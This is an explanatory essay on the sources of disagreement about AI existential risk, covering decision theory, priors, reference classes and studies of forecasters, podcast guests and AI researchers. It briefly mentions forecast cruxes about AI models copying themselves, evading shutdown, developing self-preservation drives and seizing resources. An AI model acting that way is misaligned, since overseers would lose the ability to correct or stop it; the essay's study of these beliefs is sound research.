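# Priors, Reference Classes and Standards of Evidence in Disagreements About AI Risk

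## What does it mean to say that a disagreement is about values or about evidence?

Some people who study advanced artificial intelligence put the chance that it will cause an *existential catastrophe* this century (human extinction, or a permanent and drastic collapse of humanity's prospects) at one in five or more. Others have read the same arguments and put it nearer one in a thousand. Commentators usually explain such gaps by saying that the two sides have different evidence or that they care about different things. Some researchers suspect a further source of disagreement, which is that the two sides may differ over which past cases resemble advanced AI, how far to trust an argument that nobody can yet test, and what would count as evidence at all. Whether this is a separate source depends on what the usual two explanations cover.

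### Probabilities and stakes

The division into evidence and values comes from decision theory, the study of rational choice. In decision theory, a choice depends on how probable the chooser thinks each outcome is and on how good or bad each outcome would be. A person's *credence* in a claim is how probable they think it is, as a number from 0 to 1. Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, gave the example of a skater who thinks the ice on a lake is four times as likely to hold as to break, which is a credence of 0.8 that it will hold. If an afternoon's skating is as good (+1) as a soaking is bad (−1), trying the ice has an expected value of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Staying on the bank has a value of 0, so the skater should go.

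Two people might stay on the bank for unrelated reasons. One agrees that the ice will probably hold but has a weak heart and rates a soaking at −5, so the expected value of skating is 0.8 − 1 = −0.2. The other minds a soaking no more than Jeffrey's skater does but has a credence of only 0.4 that the ice will hold, so the expected value is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. A dry suit might persuade the first person to skate by making a soaking less bad, but the second would need evidence that the ice will hold, such as a measurement of its thickness.

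Jeffrey concluded that once a decision follows from a person's credences and utilities (the numbers for how good or bad the outcomes are), a critic can fault it only by faulting the credences or the utilities. On this two-way picture, if two people both choose rationally but choose differently, they must differ in their credences or their utilities. The picture assumes that they combine credences and utilities by the same rule. Jeffrey also discusses a different rule, minimax, which picks the option whose worst case is least bad, and which he regards as extreme pessimism. A defender of the two-way picture can count a preference for that much caution as another value.

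People care about the sorting because the two kinds of dispute seem to need different treatment. Norton, in *Epistemic Virtues and Epistemic Values*, describes the traditional contrast: if two people contradict each other on a matter of fact, at least one of them is wrong, whereas two people can hold contradictory values without either being wrong. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, draw the practical consequence in a study of public debates about AI. Evidence can presumably settle a dispute about causes, while a dispute about values calls for negotiation. (They set verbal disputes apart, since a definition can clear those up.)

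### When a small chance justifies a precaution

For a precaution that one either takes or leaves, the calculation shrinks to a single comparison. Let *C* be the cost of the precaution, *L* the loss it would prevent and *p* the credence that the loss will otherwise happen. Acting costs *C* for certain. Doing nothing costs *pL* on average. So acting is better when *pL* > *C*, which is to say when

*p* > *C*/*L*.

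Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, recommend that if protection costs a tenth of the damage, users of weather forecasts should protect themselves whenever the forecast probability exceeds 0.1. They add that the loss can include human suffering, provided that somebody is willing to put a number on it. The same credence can justify opposite actions, depending on the stakes. In an example from *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026), an answer has a 0.30 probability of containing a fault. Sending it for review is worthwhile if the review costs 20% of the loss it would prevent, but not if it costs 40%.

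In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, two groups of forecasters ended with median credences of 20% and 0.12% that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Suppose a precaution would remove that risk entirely. Someone at 20% should take it if the loss from a catastrophe is more than 5 times the precaution's cost, while someone at 0.12% should take it only if the loss is more than about 833 times the cost. If the loss is 100 times the cost, the precaution is worth taking only when the risk is above 1%, so the two people will disagree about it even if they have the same values.

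For a difference in values to cancel this gap, the less worried person would have to think the loss about 167 times as large, relative to the cost, as the more worried person does (0.20 divided by 0.0012). This is possible. Someone who counts only the roughly 8 billion people now alive and someone who also counts a trillion or two future people would differ by about that much. But the less worried person would have to be the one who counts the future people. If the more worried person cares more about distant generations, the difference in values widens the gap in what the two would do.

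A defender of the two-way picture will say that a dispute like this one is mostly about evidence. Koçak and colleagues give this view some support. They compared the statements of Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who thinks the catastrophic risks are overstated, with those of Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks nobody can control a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) in the long run. Both treat human extinction as unacceptable. This agreement is weaker support than it sounds, since two people can both call an outcome "unacceptable" while differing 167-fold over what they would give up to avoid it.

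In *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, Chappell complains that when fellow philosophers confidently dismiss AI risk, it is usually unclear whether the disagreement is empirical or decision-theoretic. They may be confident that the risk is negligible, or they may grant that it is not negligible but think that people should ignore it anyway. Chappell finds both positions unreasonable and argues that even a 1% chance of building, within a decade, a technology that humanity might not survive justifies urgent research and precautions.

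Jeffrey finds this way of arguing as far back as Plato's *Meno*, where Meno doubts that inquiry can ever discover anything. Socrates first replies about probability, trying to show that success is more likely than Meno supposes. Then he concedes that Meno may be right but says that people are better off inquiring anyway. Jeffrey reads this second reply as a point about utility. If knowledge is worth 1,000 units, inquiry can be rational even when the chance of success is 0.001.

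One reader of Chappell's post put the chance of superintelligence arriving in any particular decade at far less than 1%. The reader added that even at 1%, safety work would be a poor cause, because plenty of people already do it and nobody can usefully study a technology that does not exist. This second objection is mostly a belief about what the research would achieve, although it looks decision-theoretic. That belief enters the threshold rule through *L*, the loss that a precaution actually prevents. If the research would remove only a hundredth of the risk, *L* shrinks a hundredfold and the threshold rises a hundredfold. The stakes side of the rule therefore also contains empirical beliefs, so one cannot infer a person's values directly from it.

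### Shared evidence, different conclusions

If the dispute is about credences, the natural remedy is more evidence. How much that helps depends on where people start. A *prior* is the credence a person starts from before taking a given piece of evidence into account. The *likelihood ratio* of an observation is how much more probable the observation is if a claim is true than if it is false, and it measures how strongly the observation supports the claim. Bayes' rule connects them. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability for a claim divided by the probability against it, so that a credence of 0.2 becomes odds of 1 to 4:

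posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

Suppose one person's prior that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 is 20%, and another's is 0.12%. A laboratory then reports that a new AI model has copied itself to outside computers to avoid a shutdown. Both people agree that this is ten times as probable if AI will cause such a catastrophe as if it won't. The first person's odds rise from 0.25 to 2.5, a credence of 71%. The second person's rise from about 0.0012 to 0.012, a credence of 1.2%. They agreed on the strength of the same evidence and both became more worried, but the gap between them grew from about 20 percentage points to about 70.

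More reports of equal strength would have these effects:

| Reports so far | Starting at 20% | Starting at 0.12% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0.12% |
| 1 | 71% | 1.2% |
| 2 | 96% | 11% |
| 3 | 99.6% | 55% |
| 4 | 99.96% | 92% |

The first person's odds stay about 208 times the second's in every row, but their credences eventually converge. The standard answer to worries about priors is that enough evidence outweighs them, which is a good answer when evidence is plentiful. For it to work here, four separate reports must arrive before anyone has to decide, and each must still be ten times as probable on the one hypothesis as on the other, given the earlier reports.

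People may also disagree about the likelihood ratio. Someone who thinks the laboratory's report is equally probable whether or not a catastrophe is coming gives it a ratio of 1, so the report should not change their probability of catastrophe.

### Inductive risk

The two-way picture needs a clean line between estimating a probability and deciding what to do about it. A well-known challenge to that line concerns *inductive risk*, the risk of accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one, with the harm that follows from each mistake. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists make moral judgments in the course of doing science. Evidence never verifies a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We want far more confidence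 that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Rudner wondered what probability the Manhattan Project physicists had demanded for the hypothesis that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever asked themselves the question in that form. The idea goes back at least to William James in 1896, as Hicks notes in a review of *Exploring Inductive Risk*, and Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, restated it for the present debate.

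Jeffrey replied that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses, not accept them, and leave decisions to whoever has to act. He argued that how serious an error would be about a hypothesis such as "this vaccine contains no live virus" depends on its use, since the vaccine might be for children or for pet monkeys. Rudner had anticipated this reply, writing that to report that the probability is *p* is already to accept the hypothesis that the probability is *p*. Whether that lets moral values into priors themselves is a separate dispute. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, grants that the critics had a point against Rudner's argument but defends its conclusion for scientists who advise policy makers.

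If Jeffrey is right, inductive risk is compatible with dividing disagreements into those about values and those about evidence, because the threshold rule already sets the degree of confidence a person should demand. The rule compares a credence with a ratio of losses.

### Two kinds of value

Philosophers of science also use the word "value" for qualities that scientists prize in a theory, which have little to do with good and bad outcomes. Kuhn (1977) listed five in *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. He pointed out that these are imprecise and can conflict. When astronomers had to choose between Ptolemy and Copernicus, consistency with the physics of the day favoured Ptolemy, because that physics put a stationary earth at the centre of the universe. Simplicity favoured Copernicus only if it meant using fewer circles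 to explain the broad pattern of the planets' motions, since his system needed one per planet and Ptolemy's needed two. Computing a planet's position was no easier in Copernicus's system.

An *epistemic value* is a feature that people prize because they think it helps them reach the truth. McMullin (1983), in *Values in Science*, contrasts epistemic values with *non-epistemic values*, meaning moral, political or practical ones, which have no such connection with truth in the case at hand. Steel (2010), in *Epistemic Values and the Argument from Inductive Risk*, draws a similar distinction, on which epistemic values help us attain truths, either in themselves or as a means. Douglas, in a handbook chapter also called *Values in Science*, counts doubts about this distinction among the main challenges to the ideal of a science free of moral and political values.

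The "values" in the two-way picture are non-epistemic, but people can also differ stubbornly over epistemic values. McMullin's example is the argument between Niels Bohr and Albert Einstein over quantum theory. They did not dispute its predictions. Einstein thought the theory was incoherent, inconsistent with the rest of physics and not simple enough. Bohr admitted that it conflicted with classical physics but gave more weight to its predictive successes. McMullin adds that they also held different metaphysical beliefs, so epistemic values only partly explain the disagreement. Still, the dispute does not fit the two-way picture well, since it would be odd to attribute it to one man having data that the other lacked, and odder to attribute it to different views about what would be good for the world.

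### Judgments that fit neither box

Something similar happened in the discussion under Chappell's post. People often estimate a prior for a new kind of event by choosing a *reference class*, which is a set of past cases, and looking up the *base rate*, which is how often the outcome occurred in that class. The reader who objected compared the coming decade with all possible decades, nearly all of which bring no superintelligence. Chappell preferred to compare it with decades that already feature startling progress in AI and experts who take the possibility seriously. Another participant started from a 25% chance within a century, spread it evenly over ten decades, divided the result by five, and still had 0.5% for the next decade. These people all had the same history to draw on. A participant who leaned towards Chappell's side said that the sceptic probably had most of the relevant evidence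 already, so there was little point in reciting it.

The objector also held that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. This is an *epistemic standard*, a rule or habit for deciding what counts as evidence, how strongly it counts, or how much is needed to accept a claim. Standards matter here because much of the case for worrying about AI consists of *theoretical arguments*, which draw conclusions about future AI mainly from general premises, with little direct observation. One person may treat such an argument as strong evidence and another as almost none. Asking them for a *crux*, a question whose answer would change a person's view on the dispute, will do little to resolve their disagreement if they also disagree about what the answer would show.

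Philosophers disagree about whether people with the same evidence can rationally hold different credences. The view that they can is called *permissivism*, and the view that they cannot is called *uniqueness*. Suppose two people share all their evidence but hold credences of 20% and 0.12%. If uniqueness is true, at least one has reasoned badly, and their disagreement is about evidence even if more data would not resolve it. If permissivism is true, both may be reasonable. People could then disagree about a probability without either being at fault, a feature that traditionally distinguished questions of value.

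The claim at issue is that choices of prior, reference class and epistemic standard are not clearly matters of either values or evidence. They differ from values in the ordinary sense because they affect how probable someone thinks a catastrophe is, not how bad they think it would be. But evidence alone doesn't settle them, since two people can share every observation and still choose differently.

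## What have studies found that people disagree about when they disagree about AI risk?

The most detailed study of real disputants grew out of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting contest that the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Subject specialists and *superforecasters* (generalists with outstanding records of predicting world events) estimated various dangers to humanity and had an incentive to share persuasive arguments. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, the median superforecaster gave 0.38%, and neither group persuaded the other much. They were often closer about the near term. Superforecasters expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and experts expected it in 2030, but AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. According to the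 You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a follow-up in September 2025 found that both groups had badly underestimated near-term progress. The superforecasters had given a 9.7% chance to AI benchmark results that then occurred.

Some readers of the tournament's results thought that the participants had not argued enough. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many of them had barely encountered the case for AI risk before, and that a couple of months, shared with a dozen other questions, was too little time to absorb it. Peter McCluskey, who took part, noticed no one among the experts who knew machine learning well. The institute therefore ran a second study, in which people who disagreed strongly spent two months on AI alone. The medians of 20% and 0.12% in the previous section come from that study.

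### The adversarial collaboration of 2023

In an *adversarial collaboration*, opponents work together, usually with neutral moderators, to establish what evidence would change their minds. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues ran one with 22 people in April and May 2023 and described it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). Rosenberg and co-authors published a journal article on the same project, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, in *Risk Analysis* in December 2025.

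Eleven of the participants, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, were "sceptics" who had put the chance of AI-caused extinction below 1% in the tournament. The other eleven were "concerned" participants, whom the team expected to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. They were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject, and the team found them partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study. Over the eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics had extra reading, including a Holden Karnofsky essay series arguing that this may be the most important century in history, and most of them attended question sessions with AI risk experts. All the participants argued on a private forum. Every two weeks, each also had a call with one opponent to summarise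 each other's views and then look for cruxes.

The study counted an event as an existential catastrophe only if humanity went extinct or collapsed so badly that world output stayed below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years. A disaster that killed most people would not count if the survivors later rebuilt.

The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%. The two groups' final forecasts did not overlap, since the highest among the sceptics was 2% and the lowest among the concerned participants was 2.4%. Five sceptics raised their forecasts and four lowered them, while six concerned participants lowered theirs and none raised them. Even this slight convergence owed little to the debate. OpenAI had just released GPT-4, and three of the six concerned participants who lowered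 their forecasts said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously.

### Did they misunderstand each other?

Rosenberg and colleagues report moderate evidence that the groups had engaged with each other's arguments. At the end of the project, each participant listed the three best arguments on each side. Concerned participants listed much the same sceptical arguments as the sceptics themselves did: that extinction requires many things to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard, that the case for AI risk is mostly theoretical, and that people have controlled dangerous technologies before.

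When listing strong arguments for concern, sceptics were much more likely than concerned participants to include the need for caution about extreme dangers, even unlikely ones. This argument is about stakes, so a person can accept it without changing their estimate of the probability. Some sceptics accepted it. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another thought that policy should be the same whether the chance of AI killing 60% of humanity was 1% or 25%, because both are far above the threshold for taking precautions.

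People can summarise an argument without appreciating its strength, and a few participants on each side complained that the other side had misunderstood them. But these sceptics had already spent the equivalent of two working weeks on the subject, and it seems very unlikely that another two weeks of reading would have raised their estimate from 0.12% to 20%.

### Different expectations for 2030

The groups may have disagreed because they expected different things from AI over the next few years, in which case learning what the world looks like in 2030 should bring their views closer together. Participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, and the team turned the most promising into 33 questions for ten-minute forecasts and four for forecasts of about an hour. Participants estimated the probability of each event and the probability of an existential catastrophe if it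 happened. The team then calculated the implied probability of catastrophe if the event did not happen.

The best shared crux concerned METR, an organisation (then called ARC Evals) that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The question was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown in the outside world. Two opponents whom Rosenberg and colleagues call Blake and Yael were the median pair for this question, and they gave these chances of an existential catastrophe by 2100:

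| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer is known | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If evaluators find the abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If they do not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Blake gave the finding a 15% chance and Yael gave it 31.5%. The team combined these into 22.2% by taking the geometric mean of their odds. The gap would be 30.3 points if the finding held and 19.2 points if it didn't, so the expected gap is 0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2, or about 21.7 points. Learning the answer should bring the pair about one point closer. On the team's logarithmic measure of disagreement, it removes 5.35% of the gap.

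The alarming finding would push Blake and Yael further apart in percentage points, just as evidence did in the previous section's example of two people with different priors. They would converge only if there were no such finding by 2030, because Yael would become less worried. The median sceptic would respond more strongly than Blake, going from about 0.1% to 1%, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of roughly 10. However, the sceptics' median estimate of the chance of such a finding was only 1%. The median concerned participant would stay at about 25%. Some in that group would be more worried because dangerous AI had arrived sooner, while others would be reassured that evaluators had caught it.

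Some other cruxes for one group mattered little to the other. Both groups gave a 5% chance that by 2030 the *alignment problem* (how to make AI systems reliably pursue what people want) would have a theoretical solution that most people who had thought carefully about it would endorse. If that happened, the median concerned participant would lower their estimate of the risk to 2%, while the median sceptic would not change theirs. The groups seem to give different weight to theory, although sceptics may have distrusted the experts who were to judge whether the solution worked, since the concerned side chose them. Six questions, including whether American economic growth would average 4% a year or more, would not change the median view in either group. On a longer-range question, participants disagreed even within their own groups about whether explosive growth would be a good or a bad sign.

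These results are evidence against the idea that near-term expectations explain the dispute, but weaker evidence than the 5% figure makes them seem. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot coherently expect to change that estimate much. If they had more than a 10% chance of ending up at 1% or higher, their average future estimate would exceed 0.1%, and they should already have raised their current one. Participants also considered events one at a time, and several surprises together might close much more of the gap. It is safer to conclude that no single pre-2030 event that participants tested was the main source of the disagreement.

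### Different expectations for the next thousand years

Beliefs about the longer run account for more of the disagreement. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that "powerful AI", meaning AI that outperforms humans at cognitive work in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, would arrive by 2100. The median concerned participant gave 88%. The two groups disagreed about what would happen after that. Asked when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future, the median concerned participant said 2045 and the median sceptic said 2450. Three of the eleven sceptics said it would never happen.

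Sceptics expected that some important tasks would still need people, that robots would lag behind software and that businesses would be slow to adopt new systems. They gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not use it widely, compared with 4% in the concerned group. The groups also disagreed about such an AI's goals. Sceptics thought that only a small fraction of possible goals call for killing everyone. Concerned participants thought that almost any ambitious goal would give a powerful AI a reason to take the resources that people live on.

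The researchers then asked about a wider set of bad outcomes from AI: extinction, the loss of half the human population, or average human well-being below 4 on a 10-point scale. The median forecasts were:

| Period | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| At some point in the thousand years | 30% | 40% |

(The columns do not add up because each figure is a separate median.) For this wider set before 2100, the concerned group's median was less than five times the sceptics', compared with 167 times for an existential catastrophe. Much of the gap therefore depends on the strict definition of existential catastrophe, but some of it remains under a looser one. The median probability that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100 was 32% in the concerned group and 1% among the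 sceptics.

I would be tempting to conclude that the two groups mostly agree and differ only about dates.

The agreement over a thousand years is tentative, though, since nobody has a record of forecasting the year 2900 and many participants stressed how unsure they were. The gap between the groups' dates also needs explaining, because one median was four centuries later than the other even though both groups were looking at the same AI models in the spring of 2023.

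### Different ways of reasoning

Rosenberg and colleagues noticed that arguments about AI repeatedly turned into arguments about how to make predictions in general. The sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, and that a rapid end to humanity is therefore unlikely. The concerned participants started from what happens when a more intelligent species arrives, as when humans spread across the world and large mammals died out on most continents. Both starting points generalise from real history, and someone can accept both histories without knowing which one AI belongs to. Participants also brought up the Industrial Revolution, the growth that followed earlier technologies, and Y2K, the fear that computers would fail at the start of the year 2000.

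Some concerned participants doubted that forecasts of AI risk should rely much on any reference class. One of them, Wesley, told Blake that reference classes were less appropriate in this field than in ordinary forecasting, and so preferred to argue about AI directly. Blake thought that "reality usually overwhelms theory" unless the theory has a firm basis in something like mathematics, but did not dismiss the individual steps of those arguments. Another sceptic, Gus, had followed the arguments for *instrumental convergence*, the idea that agents with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as resources and their own survival. Gus had discussed enough thought experiments at college to distrust them, and doubted that the two sides would ever settle the question.

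Stella, a concerned participant, gave perhaps the best statement of the sceptics' view, which is that long chains of reasoning with vague concepts and no direct evidence are themselves a reference class, and that such arguments are often wrong. The groups also disagreed about whether survival or extinction requires many things to happen, and about which is the extraordinary claim.

The forecasts show the same split in a more measurable way. Of all the questions due to resolve by 2030, each group's most informative one was about its own kind of expert. For the sceptics, it was whether in 2030 the median superforecaster from the tournament would put the chance of AI-caused extinction at 5% or more. For the concerned participants, it was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would say by then that they had halved their estimates of the chance of existential catastrophe.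 The team compared the value of each answer with that of an oracle that reveals whether the catastrophe will happen. For the median sceptic, the answer about superforecasters had 1.15% of the oracle's value and the answer about alignment researchers had none. For the median concerned participant, the figures were 0.43% and 2.43%.

Participants probably reasoned that if people whose judgment they trust had changed their minds, some good evidence must have turned up. The researchers doubt that they were simply deferring to their friends. Participants would not draw the same inference about people whose judgment they distrust. Gus said that the alignment researchers think very differently, and that if they could not convince Gus now, their changing their minds later might not mean much either. This matters because most people rely on experts for evidence that they cannot assess themselves. If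 each side trusts only experts who reason as it does, neither can take in such evidence from the other side's experts.

The two questions were asymmetric, however. One was about superforecasters becoming more worried, and the other was about alignment researchers becoming less worried. A sceptic at 0.1% learns little from hearing that someone has come down from 30% to 15%, since 15% is still far higher than the sceptic's own figure. The sceptic could ignore the news without distrusting the researchers. It would be fairer to ask each group how it would respond if the other side's experts unexpectedly changed sides, for instance if alignment researchers fell below 0.1%.

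Rosenberg and colleagues also argue, correctly, that if the dispute were only about facts about AI, people should change their minds when they learn a new fact. But they acknowledge that the participants began with different priors and got little new evidence from two months of discussion. People with different priors and identical epistemic standards would also have kept disagreeing. What the participants wrote about theory and reference classes is better evidence that their standards differ, but it is qualitative, and the team presents it as a set of observations rather than a full analysis.

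It is also unclear what causes what. Most of the sceptics were superforecasters, and all the concerned participants were domain experts, many of whom the team had found through circles that already worried about AI. Distrust of theory might make people sceptical about AI risk, or both might come from a forecaster's training. Several concerned participants had good short-run forecasting records, but with eleven people on each side, the study cannot separate these possibilities. The researchers say they do not know why the groups differ on these larger questions, but they mention knowledge of AI, professional training, personality and social incentives as possible reasons.

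These forecasts should be treated with caution. Most research on forecasting skill concerns geopolitical events up to two years ahead, and there is no evidence that anyone can forecast technology well over many decades. Little is known about conditional forecasts of any length. The team asked participants to suppose that by 2030 AI would kill large and growing numbers of people in two separate events. After about ten minutes' thought, the concerned group's median forecast of existential catastrophe under this condition was 37%. When the team asked for about an hour's thought, the median fell to 17%, which was below the group's starting point, and individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. Concerned participants often said that new policies would hardly affect their forecasts, but several later changed their forecasts because of new policies.

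### Arguments on a podcast

Koçak and colleagues studied what speakers had already said in public, which avoided the problem of recruiting people. The version of their paper dated 29 September 2026 covers nearly all of the first 493 episodes of Lex Fridman's podcast, which features long interviews with scientists, technologists and others. Its title and figures differ from those of the first version. The researchers used language models to break each guest's argument into a conclusion and its premises. Two models did each step independently, and a third compared their work and made the final decision.

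They sorted the premises into five types:

- A factual premise is about the present or past, such as Roman Yampolskiy's premise that nobody has ever kept complex software free of bugs indefinitely.
- A forecast is about the future, such as his claim that AI systems will eventually modify themselves.
- A causal premise connects a cause with an effect. Yann LeCun's claim that gradual development lets engineers add safeguards as they go is one.
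- A definitional premise settles what a term covers.
- An evaluative premise says that something is good or bad.

The corpus contained 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 87 were optimistic and 106 pessimistic. The researchers paired every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one by a different speaker, which gave 9,182 pairs. The models judged that in 7,526 of them nobody could consistently hold both conclusions, and then looked for the premises that clashed. A clash counts as a *root* disagreement if it does not depend on another one, so that settling the others would leave it standing. The shares were:

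| Type of root disagreement | Observed share | Share expected from how often speakers used such premises |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecast | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Factual | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Evaluative | 11.1% | 16.6% |

Disagreements about definitions make up the remaining 4% or so. Speakers talked about facts more than anything else but clashed over them only half as often as expected. They also clashed over values less than expected. The method can detect disputes about values, however. In the debate about AI companions and human relationships, these made up 33.4% of all clashes, which was more than expected, although the sample was too small to rule out chance.

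People often leave their values unspoken, so a transcript may make them seem to agree more than they do. Koçak and colleagues respond to this concern in two ways. First, their method reconstructs premises that an argument needs but the speaker never states, and 42.5% of the evaluative premises in the data were reconstructed this way. Second, they say that the institute's adversarial collaboration, in which participants had months to bring out unstated values, reached the same conclusion about the source of the disagreement.

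The first reply works well when a value is a missing step in an argument. If a speaker says that AI will widen inequality and so governments must act, the models can supply the premise that inequality is bad. But a value can also influence how much evidence a speaker demands or which risks they examine, and then no step is missing. The second reply is weaker because the collaboration selected people by their probability estimates and asked them mainly for more estimates, so a disagreement over how much to sacrifice for future generations was unlikely to show up. Its 2024 report leaves open whether factors unrelated to evidence, such as motivated reasoning, helped form the participants' beliefs.

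The labels may also cover disagreements about reference classes. LeCun argued that countermeasures have followed every technological breakthrough, and Yampolskiy answered that an existential risk allows no second chance. The models classified this as a root disagreement about facts. But the two men disagree about whether that history is a guide to AI, which is a disagreement about reference classes, and neither man's argument depends on denying the other's history. LeCun also compared AI with turbojets, which engineers made safe over decades of refinement, while Yampolskiy compared permanent control of AI with a perpetual motion machine. The models classified that disagreement as causal. In the separate debate about jobs, forecasts account for 47.8% of root disagreements, and the researchers attribute this to a dispute over whether AI resembles technologies that created as many jobs as they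 destroyed.

Disputes about reference classes appear in the data under at least three different labels, and nobody has counted them. The researchers acknowledge a similar gap for disputes about what counts as good grounds for belief. Two doctoral students checked the method and accepted 196 of 200 extracted arguments without reservation, but they were checking whether the models had extracted the arguments accurately, not how the models had sorted the disagreements.

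### A survey of AI researchers

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people who work on AI, most of them academics. P(doom) is slang for the probability a person assigns to an AI catastrophe. Large surveys of the AI field had mostly asked for dates and probabilities. Field asked about beliefs that might explain such probabilities, using nine statements drawn from common objections in earlier interviews with researchers.

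The answers fell into two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to agree that future systems will have no goals, that people can always switch off a misbehaving system and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. The other saw AI as an uncontrollable agent and tended to expect advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control. Opinion was divided on most of these points, with 37% agreeing that future AIs will be tools without goals, 35% that people can always turn them off and 51% that self-preservation drives will emerge.

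The respondents' attitudes to catastrophic risk are harder to place on a single scale. About 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least about a fifth agreed with both. Like the sceptics who called 1% a high risk, these people may think others exaggerate the danger but still want someone to work on it.

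Field also tested whether respondents knew the vocabulary of AI safety. About 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had heard only the name, while 21% knew it well or fairly well. Those who knew it better were less likely to call the risks overstated. Field concludes that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with its premises.

This is plausible for some respondents, but the evidence is thin. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in the answers. Safety researchers know the terms and are also worried, and people who are already worried have more reason to read the literature. In a small experiment within the survey, each respondent read one of four texts, including a case for concern by the AI researcher Stuart Russell and, for comparison, a magazine article that did not mention existential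 risk. Opinions barely changed, and Field found no clear difference between the texts. A short passage is a weak test of whether reading the literature changes minds, but the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration had far more exposure and hardly changed their views either.

In written comments, some respondents complained about method. One objected that the assigned reading offered "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Another thought it unscientific to extrapolate from a graph because trends cannot predict the future. Familiarity with more terms would not answer either objection. None of the nine statements covered how much a theoretical argument or a trend should count, so the survey cannot show how common such objections are, overall or in each cluster. Only about 10% of the people Field contacted replied, and those with strong views on AI safety may have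 been more willing to reply.

### The disagreements that nobody has measured

All three studies found that people differ a great deal in what they expect of future AI, especially in how fast it will become dangerous and whether anyone will be able to control it. The studies also make it hard to believe that the dispute is mainly over whether human extinction would be bad, or that one side has never heard the other's case. The differences in expectations can fairly be called empirical, but the studies do not explain how people with much the same information come to expect such different things. In each study, some of the disagreement is about how to draw expectations from that information. This appears in the collaboration as a difference in worldview, in the podcast data under labels meant for other things, and in the survey as free-text comments.

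None of the studies held the evidence fixed and measured how much weight each side gave it. The collaboration's conditional forecasts come closest, because both groups considered the same event, but the participants did not always imagine it the same way. If they were told that an AI had resisted being shut down, a worried person might picture it defying a government, while a sceptic might picture a laboratory demonstration that barely met the definition. They could then update differently because they imagined different events rather than because they had different standards of evidence. Researchers could reduce this problem by describing the evidence in full and asking each participant how probable that evidence would be if a catastrophe were coming, and how probable if one were not.

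Researchers could also ask the same people about subjects unrelated to AI where a long theoretical argument conflicts with the obvious reference class. If the sceptics discount such arguments on every subject, they have a general standard of evidence, and researchers could check how well it has worked on questions with known answers. If they discount such arguments only when the subject is AI, the supposed standard may just be another way of expressing their view of AI.

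## Which past cases should advanced AI be compared with?

The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration tended to compare AI with earlier technologies, while the concerned participants compared it with the arrival of humans among other animals. Either comparison can supply a base rate, but AI resembles both cases in some respects, so a person must first decide which resemblance is relevant.

### One case, many classes

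Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*. It arises when a case belongs to two classes, neither class includes the other, and the outcome occurred at different rates in them. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, use the example of a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom only ten paid. Ten of the spectators are former Boy Scouts, and nine of those paid. Three are Canadians, and two of those paid. Alfred is a Canadian former Boy Scout. The chance that Alfred did not pay is 99% going by the whole crowd, 10% going by the scouts and 33% going by the Canadians. Canadian former scouts would be the natural class to use, but Alfred is the only one. (With these particular numbers, counting gives the answer. Nine scouts and two Canadians would make eleven payers, and there were only ten, so the one person who is both must have paid. If eleven people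 had paid, the puzzle would return.)

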